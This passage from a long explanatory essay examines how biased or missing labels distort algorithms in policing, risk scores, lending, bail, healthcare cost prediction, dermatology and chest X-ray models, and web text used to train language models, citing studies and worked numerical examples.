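The two studies are compatible, since one compared two ways of choosing boxes and the other compared having boxes with having none. Jabri's results also complicate the idea of a runaway loop. If patrols deter burglars, fewer burglaries enter the records, so the software becomes less likely to flag the same box again. But reports of gunshots, which were also an input to the forecasts, rose in the boxes, and that would make the software more likely to flag those boxes again. The extra traffic stops were not an input,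 but they could burden Black drivers even without a feedback loop.

### Risk scores trained on re-arrest

Courts in most American states use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Developers can't observe whether someone commits another crime, so they use a new arrest as the label. Past arrests are usually an input as well.

Suppose the police make an arrest for one in ten offences by members of group A and one in five by members of group B. Someone in A with two arrests has then committed about 20 offences, and someone in B with two arrests about 10, but a score based on arrests would treat them alike. The score might still predict new arrests accurately for both groups and so pass a test against arrest records, much as the program at St George's matched the decisions of the panel it copied.

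Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the size of this effect in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They used the arrest records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, to calculate the scores that four existing tools would give them. Among people of the same age and sex with similar arrest records, Black people's scores were higher than white people's by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

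They then estimated how many offences had not led to an arrest. For drug offences and drunk driving, they used a national survey that asks people about their own behaviour, and for theft and violence they used a survey of victims. They divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate to estimate its total offences, then distributed those without an arrest among the people in their sample. When they compared people with similar estimated offences instead of similar arrests, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 percentage points.

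These figures are rough. The arrest rates come from national surveys and may not fit one county in Texas, and nobody knows which individuals committed the missing offences. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because it holds whenever offences by Black people are more likely to lead to an arrest, though that may not be true for some offences. Developers can also observe re-arrest only for people who were not in jail.

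### Where the police use it now

In 2015 almost sixty American cities used PredPol, according to Jabri. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in the spring of 2020 after years of local opposition, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. That June, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Oakland, where Lum and Isaac had set their simulation, followed in January 2021 with a ban that also covered biometric surveillance, such as face recognition. PredPol, which had changed its name to Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

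Other police forces have kept or adopted similar methods. Semsar and colleagues report that the Baltimore police began using predictive models around 2018, and *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* says that more departments were using data-driven methods than ever before, even as some cities banned them. No complete public list shows which forces use which software, or whether their forecasts include crimes that officers discovered.

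Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban generally doesn't apply to software that predicts where crimes will happen, the kind that Lum and Isaac studied.

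## Outcomes known only for the people who were accepted: lending, bail and hiring

A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. A court only learns how a defendant behaves before trial if a judge releases her, and an employer only learns how well people work if it hires them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. The records include features for everyone considered, but labels only for the people an earlier decision-maker accepted, so past prejudice can determine whose outcomes are in the sample.

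Often most of the outcomes are missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public records of 390,644 loan applications to the American company LendingClub in 2012. The company rejected 337,277 of them (86%), and nobody knows whether those people would have repaid. Of the 53,367 people who got loans, 8,644 defaulted. The recorded loan amounts also aren't quite comparable, because a rejected applicant's is the amount requested, while a borrower's may be a smaller amount that the company agreed to lend.

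Outcome labels are usually sounder than a hiring panel's opinion, since a loan is either repaid or not. But people with labels may differ from those without them.

### A lender with equal repayment rates

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The lender approves 90 in group A and 30 in group B, and 90% of the approved applicants in each group repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
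| Approved, repaid | 81 | 27 |
| Approved, defaulted | 9 | 3 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 10 | 70 |
| Repayment rate if no refused applicant would repay | 81% | 27% |
| Repayment rate if every refused applicant would repay | 91% | 97% |

The true repayment rate of all applicants lies between 81% and 91% for group A, and between 27% and 97% for group B. The equal rates among the lender's borrowers are therefore consistent with group B being far less reliable than group A, equally reliable, or more reliable. Each range is as wide as the share of applicants the lender refused, so a larger sample collected in the same way would not narrow it. For the LendingClub applicants, the range runs from 11% to 98%.

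Equal opportunity, the standard that compares true positive rates, is just as hard to check. The lender approved 27 people in group B who repaid, but between 27 and 97 people in the group would have repaid, so its true positive rate could be anything from 28% to 100%. If the lender uses only approved applicants in the calculation, it will get 100% for both groups, because it approved everyone it is counting. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that, for this measure and two others, a gap of zero among the accepted doesn't guarantee a gap of zero among everyone. Demographic parity can be checked without knowing outcomes, and the lender's approval rates of 90% and 30% are unequal.

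### How the lender chose

The approved applicants may still reveal something about the refused ones, depending on how the lender chose between them.

If the lender had chosen its 30 borrowers from group B at random, their repayment rate of 90% would be a good estimate for the other 70, apart from the ordinary error of a small sample.

Suppose the lender selected applicants only by a recorded feature, the income on their application form, and chose at random among people with similar incomes. In group B, it approved 24 of the 40 people with high incomes, and 23 of them repaid. It approved 6 of the 60 with low incomes, and 4 repaid. The repayment rate of approved people at each income level can then be used to estimate the rate for refused people at that level. About 38 of the 40 and 40 of the 60 would repay, so the estimated repayment rate for the whole group is 78%, compared with 90% among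 those approved. Reweighting uses the same reasoning.

This correction works only if the lender accepted some people with every combination of features, a condition called overlap. If the lender had refused everyone with a low income, its records would not show how such people repay. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is an unreasonable assumption when experts make the decisions. A judge trying to predict the same outcome as the model will give some defendants almost no chance of release.

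A lender can also select records by outcome, once it knows which borrowers repaid. Suppose a bank keeps the files of every borrower who defaulted but only a random tenth of the files of those who repaid. A model trained on these files will greatly overestimate the risk of default. No one can detect the error from the files alone, but anyone who knows the bank's overall default rate can correct it by counting each repaid loan ten times.

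In the income example, a loan officer may have picked those 6 low-income applicants for a reason missing from the data, such as a secure job that they mentioned but the form didn't ask about. The 54 applicants the officer refused would then repay at a lower rate than 4 in 6. The data can't show how much lower, or even whether the officer chose this way, because choosing at random could have produced identical records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges probably rely on such private information, as do borrowers when deciding whether to accept a lender's terms.

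Prejudice can make its victims look better in such data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) studies police searches, where the data show whether someone was carrying contraband only if officers searched that person. Suppose half the people in each group have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 30% chance, and officers can tell which is which from behaviour they don't record. They search everyone they stop in group B, but only the more suspicious half in group A. They will find contraband on 30% of the people they search in A and 20% in B, although the true rate is 20% in both. A model trained on these searches would rate group B as less likely to carry contraband, because officers also searched its less suspicious half. Heavier policing had the opposite effect in Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation because it used the number of recorded crimes, not the share of searches that found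 something.

A lender that holds one group to a higher standard may end up with unusually reliable borrowers from that group. If a model is trained as though these borrowers were typical of the group, it will overestimate how likely the group's other applicants are to repay.

### Heckman's two-step correction

Economists had the same problem with women's wages, which they could observe only for women in paid work. In 1979, the economist James Heckman proposed a correction for selection based on unrecorded factors.

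Applied to lending, the first step uses all applicants to estimate each one's chance of acceptance from recorded features $z$. The second step predicts the outcome from features $x$ among accepted applicants only, but adds a term for what acceptance reveals about unrecorded factors:

$$E[y \mid x, z, \text{accepted}] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z\gamma)}{\Phi(z\gamma)}$$

The outcome $y$ is a number, such as the amount repaid (a yes-or-no outcome needs a variant of the method). The first term, $x\beta$, is the prediction for anyone with features $x$, whether or not the lender accepted them. $\Phi(z\gamma)$ is the chance of acceptance, calculated as the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $z\gamma$, and $\phi(z\gamma)$ is the curve's height at $z\gamma$. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unrecorded influences on repayment, and $\rho$ is their correlation with the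 unrecorded influences on acceptance. If loan officers' hunches help predict who will repay, $\rho$ is positive.

The fraction is about 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance of acceptance and about 1.16 for someone with a 30% chance. The correction is therefore about six times as large for a typical borrower in group B as for one in group A. The larger correction makes sense because a person whom the lender accepted despite a low chance of acceptance probably had something in her favour that the form didn't show.

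The method assumes that the unrecorded influences jointly follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check for rejected applicants. It works much better if $z$ includes a variable that affects acceptance but not repayment, such as whether a branch had used up its lending quota for the month. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution.

### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

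Lenders have their own family of methods, called reject inference, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) defines as assigning labels to rejected cases. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to guess whether some of the rejected ones would have repaid, adds those guesses to the data and trains a second model. This assumes that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same features, or worse by some amount the lender picks. If the first model overestimates rejected applicants' chances of repaying, the second will learn from those overestimates.

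Kozodoi's 2019 paper reported that a refined version beat earlier strategies on a real credit dataset, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) concluded that reject inference is difficult and has only "modest potential" to improve a scoring model. Correcting how the model was tested was more promising than correcting how it was trained. When the lender used a corrected test to decide what share of applicants to accept, estimated profit rose by about 8%.

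*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), written by one of the 2013 study's authors, re-examines that study of a German bank, which had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The paper concludes that the data do not identify what the earlier method was supposed to correct for, because different assumptions about the 5,780 rejected applicants fit the records equally well. The result therefore depends on which assumption the analyst picks.

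The same paper cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, when a lender keeps retraining its model, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall (the true positive rate) falls sharply. The German figures show how accuracy can be high even when recall is low. A model that predicted no defaults among the bank's 4,000 borrowers would be right about 96% of them but would miss every default.

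Another way to fill in missing outcomes is to use agreement between experts. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes an approach that assumes a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. This is reasonable if they agree because such cases would very likely turn out badly. But if they share a prejudice, the method labels the cases they reject because of it as bad outcomes, and the model learns to copy the panel's decisions, as the program at St George's did.

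### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar groups of defendants. A lenient judge releases many people whom a strict one would have jailed, which shows how those people behave when released.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences in leniency between judges to compare algorithms with judges, through a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court. A strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 fail to return. The researchers remove the 20 defendants the algorithm rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, leaving 70. If those 20 include 9 of the 18 who failed to return, the remaining 70 include 9 who failed to return, compared with the strict judge's 12, so the algorithm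 has done better at the same release rate.

Everyone in this comparison has a known outcome, because the algorithm only removed people from the lenient judge's list. For the same reason, contraction can't test an algorithm that would release someone even the lenient judge jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* reports that the study found algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing repeat offences. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improves on such rules of thumb.

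In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used differences between judges to estimate what share of defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again (misconduct) if courts released everyone. If judges who release 60% of defendants see misconduct by 30% of those released, and judges who release 80% see 33%, a straight line through the two points gives 36% at a release rate of 100%. They fitted such lines and curves to 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges.

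Among defendants whom judges released, the misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. Among all defendants, the estimated rates were 43.6% for Black people and 34.6% for white people, a gap of 9 points. Judges released a smaller share of Black defendants (69.5%, against 76.7% of white defendants), so the data on released defendants understated the difference.

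The researchers then tested an algorithm that they had trained on data about released defendants, leaving out race. When they set it to release 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate, it recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Most of this gap came from people who would commit misconduct if released. By the paper's estimates, the algorithm would have released about 65% of such white defendants and 49% of such Black defendants. A test of equal opportunity that compared only people who would not commit misconduct could have missed this disparity.

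Selective labels made little difference to this last result. The algorithm's racial gap was only 1.2 points smaller when calculated from released defendants alone. That is reassuring for New York's bail courts, but they released nearly three quarters of defendants, whereas LendingClub accepted 14% of applicants. Extending a line to 100% from judges who release 70% or 80% of people requires only a short extrapolation. Starting from 14%, the estimate would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the line. The method also does not correct any bias in arrest records, since it counts a new arrest as misconduct.

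Arnold and colleagues also suggest using the method for employers and benefits examiners. An employer would need to assign applicants to recruiters roughly at random and record who assessed whom.

### Conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

The ranges in the lending example are bounds, which need no assumption about how the lender chose applicants. They can be too wide to be useful, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proves that they are sometimes enough to determine whether an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair could replace an existing one. This question resembles the last step of an American disparate impact case.

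One method fills in every missing outcome by assuming that the existing algorithm's decision would have been right. Suppose an algorithm refuses all 100 applicants who have the same recorded features. Loan officers had earlier approved 70 of these people, and 60 repaid. If the other 30 would all have defaulted, refusing everyone is wrong 60 times, and approving everyone is wrong 40 times (10 known defaults and 30 assumed ones). Approving everyone therefore makes fewer mistakes, even under the assumption least favourable to it. If the officers had approved only 50 people, of whom 43 repaid, refusal would be wrong 43 times and approval 57 times under the same assumption, so the method could not show which decision makes fewer mistakes.

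When the existing algorithm fails this test over all applicants, Liu and colleagues show how to construct a single replacement that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. The proof covers yes-or-no outcomes and measures fairness by demographic parity, so missing outcomes affect only the measurement of accuracy. It also requires some known good and some known bad outcomes for every type of applicant. They also prove that if selection depends only on recorded features and there is enough overlap, the data determine the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness, not just bounds on it. The October 2026 draft is theoretical and does not yet apply the method to real records.

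### Accepting some applicants in order to learn

A lender can also collect the missing outcomes. Suppose it picks 20 of the 70 refused applicants in group B by lottery and lends to them, and 12 repay. It can then estimate that 60% of the 70, or 42 people, would repay, which brings the group's overall repayment rate to 69%. Allowing for the small sample, the true rate is probably between about 56% and 82%, a much narrower range than 27% to 97%. Because the 20 were chosen at random, the method works even if loan officers had unrecorded reasons for the original refusals. The lottery is like tossing a coin to decide where to send the officer in the urn model.

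The lender loses money on the lottery's 8 defaults, which may also damage the borrowers' credit records. To run a similar lottery, a court would have to release people whom a judge considers dangerous, and an employer would have to hire people it expects to perform badly. Still, two papers from 2026 suggest that a lender that never takes such risks can make serious mistakes.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) considers a lender that approves everyone above a strict cutoff and keeps retraining its model on the people it approved. In the paper's most extreme example, there are two types of applicant, and all of them would repay. The model is so simple that raising one type's score lowers the other's, and it can't score the more common type higher. If it were trained on every applicant's outcome, the best it could do would be to score both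 types equally, and the lender would approve everyone. But if the model starts by scoring the rarer type slightly higher, the lender approves only them, they all repay, and retraining raises their score as far as it can go. The other 90% of applicants never get a loan. The example is artificial, but it shows that retraining on accepted applicants can take a model as far as possible from the right answer, even when every label is correct and the applicants never change.

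They propose planning for the worst outcome within a plausible range for each rejected applicant, based on similar people whom the lender accepted. If borrowers with a credit score of 600 repay 80% of the time, and the repayment rate can't change by more than 10 percentage points over 40 points of score, people with a score of 560 must repay between 70% and 90% of the time. In a lending simulation where decisions also changed people's scores, this method stayed closer than the competing methods to a model given every outcome. Reusing data from earlier rounds without the ranges did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants.

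The method requires knowing how quickly repayment can change with the score, which a lender with a strict cutoff can't learn from accepted applicants alone. The main experiments assumed that the lender already knew this. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random, so this version still depends on a lottery.

The long-term fairness paper by Valdrighi and colleagues shows how missing outcomes can distort a fairness measure. Suppose 60% of the refused applicants in both groups of the lending example would repay. The true repayment rates are 87% in group A and 69% in group B. If a model predicts that 80% of the refused applicants in each group would repay, the rates appear to be 89% and 83%, and the gap appears to be 6 points instead of 18. The model's error is 20 points for refused applicants in both groups, but it distorts group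 B's overall rate seven times as much because the lender refused seven times the share of its applicants. A lender can get a more accurate measure by predicting the missing outcomes more accurately or by refusing fewer people from the group with more outcomes missing.

The paper builds this into a program called SELLF, which is penalized when the applicants it accepts differ too much from those it rejects. The penalty leads it to accept some riskier applicants. In a simulation where repaying a loan raised a person's credit score and defaulting lowered it, programs that checked fairness only among accepted applicants had gaps in true positive rates of 30 percentage points or more. SELLF kept the gap to 5 points or less, about as well as a program that had access to everyone's outcomes.

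That fairness reduced SELLF's profit. Each program started with 1,000 units of money, and SELLF finished with 1,246, compared with 1,625 for a program that sought only profit. In a simulation of school admissions, no program met the target of bringing the two groups' pass rates within 5 points of each other. SELLF also relies on overlap in theory, though a version that always refused the least promising applicants still met the target in the lending simulation.

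## Health records that show care received rather than illness

A hospital often can't count the outcomes missing from its data, whereas a lender at least knows which applicants it refused. If a patient has diabetes but no doctor has tested her for it, her record looks the same as that of someone without diabetes, and a person who never sees a doctor has no record at all.

Suppose a health system serves 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 100 in each group have diabetes. Doctors test 80% of group A and 50% of group B, choosing whom to test without regard to who is ill. The records will show about 80 cases in A and 50 in B. Because of this measurement bias, which also affects the police records, a model trained on the health records will estimate the risk at 8% in A and 5% in B, although it is 10% in both.

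### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems try to offer them to the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

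The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its program if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending the following year, used as a proxy for need.

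At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with similar scores.

However, the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The bias came from the relationship between cost and illness. On average, Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Among people with the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis, which may mean that some of them were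 treated late.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why spending differed. Even insured patients may lack the transport, time off work or childcare they need to see a doctor. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. One trial randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

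To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A corrected algorithm probably wouldn't reach that share, because the simulation used each patient's actual number of illnesses, which an algorithm has to predict.

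### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients and features, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
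| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the total spending, which matters if the program is meant to save money. But the three models were about equally good at finding patients with high avoidable costs, which are the costs a program might reduce.

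The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the label to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same sample, features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

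The bias therefore came from using cost as the label. The manufacturer's data covered about 75 times as many patients as the hospital's and showed the same bias. More records of the same kind would only have made the algorithm better at predicting cost.

The hospital's doctors did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the program, compared with an expected 18.3% if enrolment had depended only on the score. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

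The new label is also flawed, because a count of chronic illnesses leaves out any that no doctor has diagnosed. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the study understated the gap, and a model trained to predict diagnosed illnesses would still underestimate their needs.

### Skin disease on dark skin

Medical images also under-represent some patients. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combines 29 public collections containing more than 1.1 million images. The two darkest skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, V and VI, made up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. Children made up 3.0% of the images and 31.2% of the comparison population. Few of the images came with a recorded skin type, so the researchers used a model to estimate the rest, and the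 accuracy of the 5.8% figure depends on those estimates.

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou et al., 2021) showed that leading models did worse on a more varied set of patients. The researchers created Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection with similar numbers of pictures of light, medium and dark skin, each with a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis. On DDI, the models' AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing), was 29–40% lower than in their original tests. Both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop.

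More recent tests mostly still find a gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined six studies that reported results by skin type. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave DDI's 656 photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. A model scored 3 points for listing the right one first, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for missing it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (2026) tested four consumer apps, including ChatGPT. Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, tested the model on 460 skin lesions, 92 from each of five skin tones.

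| Test | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Six studies combined, AUC | 0.89 (types I–III) | 0.82 (types IV–VI) |
| ChatGPT 5.2, average points for cancers | 1.37 (types I–II) | 0.69 (types V–VI) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, average points for cancers | 2.10 (types I–II) | 0.65 (types V–VI) |
| Four consumer apps, correct diagnoses | 25.0% (types I–II) | 18.4% (types V–VI) |
| GPT-5.2, correctly told malignant from benign | 55.4% (lightest tone) | 63.0% (darkest tone) |

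The gap for Gemini is the most striking and is unlikely to be chance, although it rests on only 49 cancers on the lightest skin and 48 on the darkest. Giving the models a patient's skin type did not significantly improve their diagnoses. The apps' results differ by nine answers out of 136, which could easily be chance.

Frederickson and colleagues found no systematic decline in accuracy on darker skin, either in telling malignant from benign lesions or in listing three possible diagnoses. But GPT-5.2 was right only 56% of the time on the first task, which is close to guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The images were also taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, so the result doesn't contradict the one from ordinary photographs.

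Skin tone may not be the main reason why these models fail on new patients. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on images of skin cancers and other growths, left it unchanged, and trained only a simple final step for each new task. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in each category, was 0.62 on familiar conditions. It was 0.21 on a collection of mostly other conditions, such as inflammation and infection, where guessing among the seven categories would give about 0.14.

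On DDI, the difference between the best-served and worst-served skin types was only 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and the darkest group wasn't always the worst. These estimates are rough because each group had 55 to 77 test images. A developer who adds many pictures of skin cancer on dark skin may still have a model that can't recognise eczema on anyone, because diseases can be under-represented as well as people.

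### Chest X-rays that a model calls healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections containing 707,626 chest X-rays. The label "no finding" meant that an X-ray showed no disease. They defined the under-diagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease whom the model labelled "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide whom a doctor should see first, these patients would wait longer.

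In the largest collection, the under-diagnosis rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For instance, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

The same groups generally had fewer false alarms, so the model classified them as healthy too often. If it had simply been less accurate for them, both kinds of error should have been more common. One possible cause is the labels, which software had extracted from clinical records. Doctors also under-diagnose some of these groups, so the model may have learned to repeat the doctors' omissions.

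Real differences in illness could explain part of the pattern, especially for age, since a much smaller share of the patients under 20 were ill. If a model can detect a patient's age from an X-ray, it will need stronger signs of disease before flagging a young person, and so will miss more illnesses in young people. The study can't show how much each cause contributed.

Newer models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on both images and text. In the same large collection, its under-diagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, reports that studies have repeatedly found such gaps and that models can encode demographic information even when nobody supplies it.

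### From one hospital to another

The same model can be fair in one hospital and unfair in another. Suppose it misses 5% of pneumonia cases and 30% of lung tumours, whoever the patient is. In the first hospital, half the ill patients in each of two groups have pneumonia and half have a tumour, so the model misses 17.5% of both groups. In the second, 80% of the ill patients in group A have pneumonia and 20% have a tumour, while the proportions in group B are the reverse. There, the model misses 10% of the ill patients in group A and 25% of those in group B.

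The evidence from real hospitals is mostly indirect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that women and younger patients had the highest under-diagnosis rates in two of the three X-ray collections. In the third, from the US National Institutes of Health, the highest rates were among men and people over 80. That hospital admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying, the collection's X-rays were labelled by a different method, and the rate for people over 80 is based on only 37 X-rays. The researchers also tested each model on the collection it had learned from, so the comparison doesn't show how one model performs at different hospitals.

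*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) tested a skin model in a new setting, using 2,500 cases from Stanford's online consultation system. According to Kunwor and colleagues, the model's errors depended more on the skin condition than on the patient's demographics. This fits the invented example, in which a different mix of diseases is enough to create a gap.

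Unfairness can also carry over from one dataset to another. The cost-based algorithm had the same bias in the manufacturer's national data as in the single hospital's data, presumably because spending on Black patients was lower for the same illness in both.

Some tests on "external" data may be less independent than they look. Gröger and colleagues found that several public collections of skin images overlap heavily or are nearly identical. A developer who trains a model on one collection and tests it on another may therefore be testing it partly on images it was trained on. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is fair to its patients should check it on those patients.

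### When the audit uses biased labels

Even a local audit has to compare the model's answers with reference answers, which usually come from the same kind of records as the training data. In the diabetes example, one model might flag only the 50 people in group B with a diagnosis, and another might flag all 100 who have the disease. Judged against the records, the first model makes no errors and the second has 50 false positives, so the audit would favour the first even though it misses half of the people who are ill.

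*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem in SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs in which experts marked features such as redness. For the same disease, the odds that the experts marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If they marked it in half the pictures of a disease on light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of those on dark skin. A model trained on these labels repeated most of the difference, with an odds ratio of 0.25 on new pictures. If the experts overlooked redness that was there, measuring the model's accuracy against their labels would make it look better on dark skin than it is.

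The dermatologists who labeled the photographs probably missed some redness on dark skin, where it is harder to see, but Li and colleagues could not confirm this. They compared the labels with descriptions written by other dermatologists, who saw only the same photographs and may have missed the same signs. The comparison also included too few photographs to settle the question.

Some software searches for labelling errors by training a model on the labels and flagging those that conflict with its predictions. In this study, the model had already learned the suspect pattern. One such program was three to four times as likely to flag a "redness present" label on dark skin as on light skin, but only about half as likely to flag a "redness absent" label. Changing the flagged labels could have made the data more biased. All three error-detection methods tested were worse at finding likely omissions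 than a simple rule based on how often each disease causes redness.

The same difficulty arises when a model outlines a tumour or a skin lesion. A common score, Dice, measures the overlap between the model's outline $M$ and the annotator's outline $A$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|M \cap A|}{|M| + |A|}$$

Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels, but annotators tend to mark only 80 of them on dark skin. A model that marks the same 80 pixels scores a perfect 1, while a model that marks the whole lesion scores 160/180, or 0.89.

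Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, propose an audit that doesn't need correct outlines. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and count the pixels where its confident predictions differ from the annotators' marks. Comparing these counts between groups shows whose outlines look less reliable, and whether they seem too large or too small. They acknowledge that the results may also reflect the model's systematic errors, which seems to have happened with redness. Their method for correcting the bias requires choosing a group with more reliable labels as the standard.

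Biopsies are a much better reference than an annotator's view of a photograph. But doctors usually biopsy only lesions that worry them, so even DDI may leave out cancers that nobody suspected. A hospital could avoid this by testing a random sample of patients, including some who seem healthy, much as the lender could learn about refused applicants by approving a few at random.

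## Text from the web: what language models absorb and what later training changes

Nobody can draw a random sample of everything people think or say, so the developer of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, begins with whatever text is already on the web. During this stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word. The word that comes next in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand.

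A group whose members write little online is under-represented in a sample of web text. The sample also includes what other people write about the group, and the model learns to predict that text whether or not it is true or fair. Developers then change the model's behaviour in post-training, for instance by training it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This can remove a bias, leave it in place or reverse it.

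### What reaches the training text

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a collection of English web pages that developers used to train T5, an earlier language model. C4 started as an April 2019 snapshot from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. The snapshot had about 1.1 billion pages in English. C4's creators dropped very short pages, pages that software rated less than 99% likely to be English, and every page containing any word from a list of obscene terms. These and other filters left 365 million pages.

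In a sample of these pages, 51.3% came from computers in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each have tens of millions of English speakers, but India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and the other three each had 0.1% as many or less. The true imbalance is probably smaller, since a Nigerian newspaper, for example, may rent a server abroad.

Dodge and colleagues used a program that guesses a text's dialect to compare the pages before and after the word-list filter. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of pages in English associated with white speakers. One reason may be that some slurs are much less offensive when members of the group they target use them, which a word list can't take into account.

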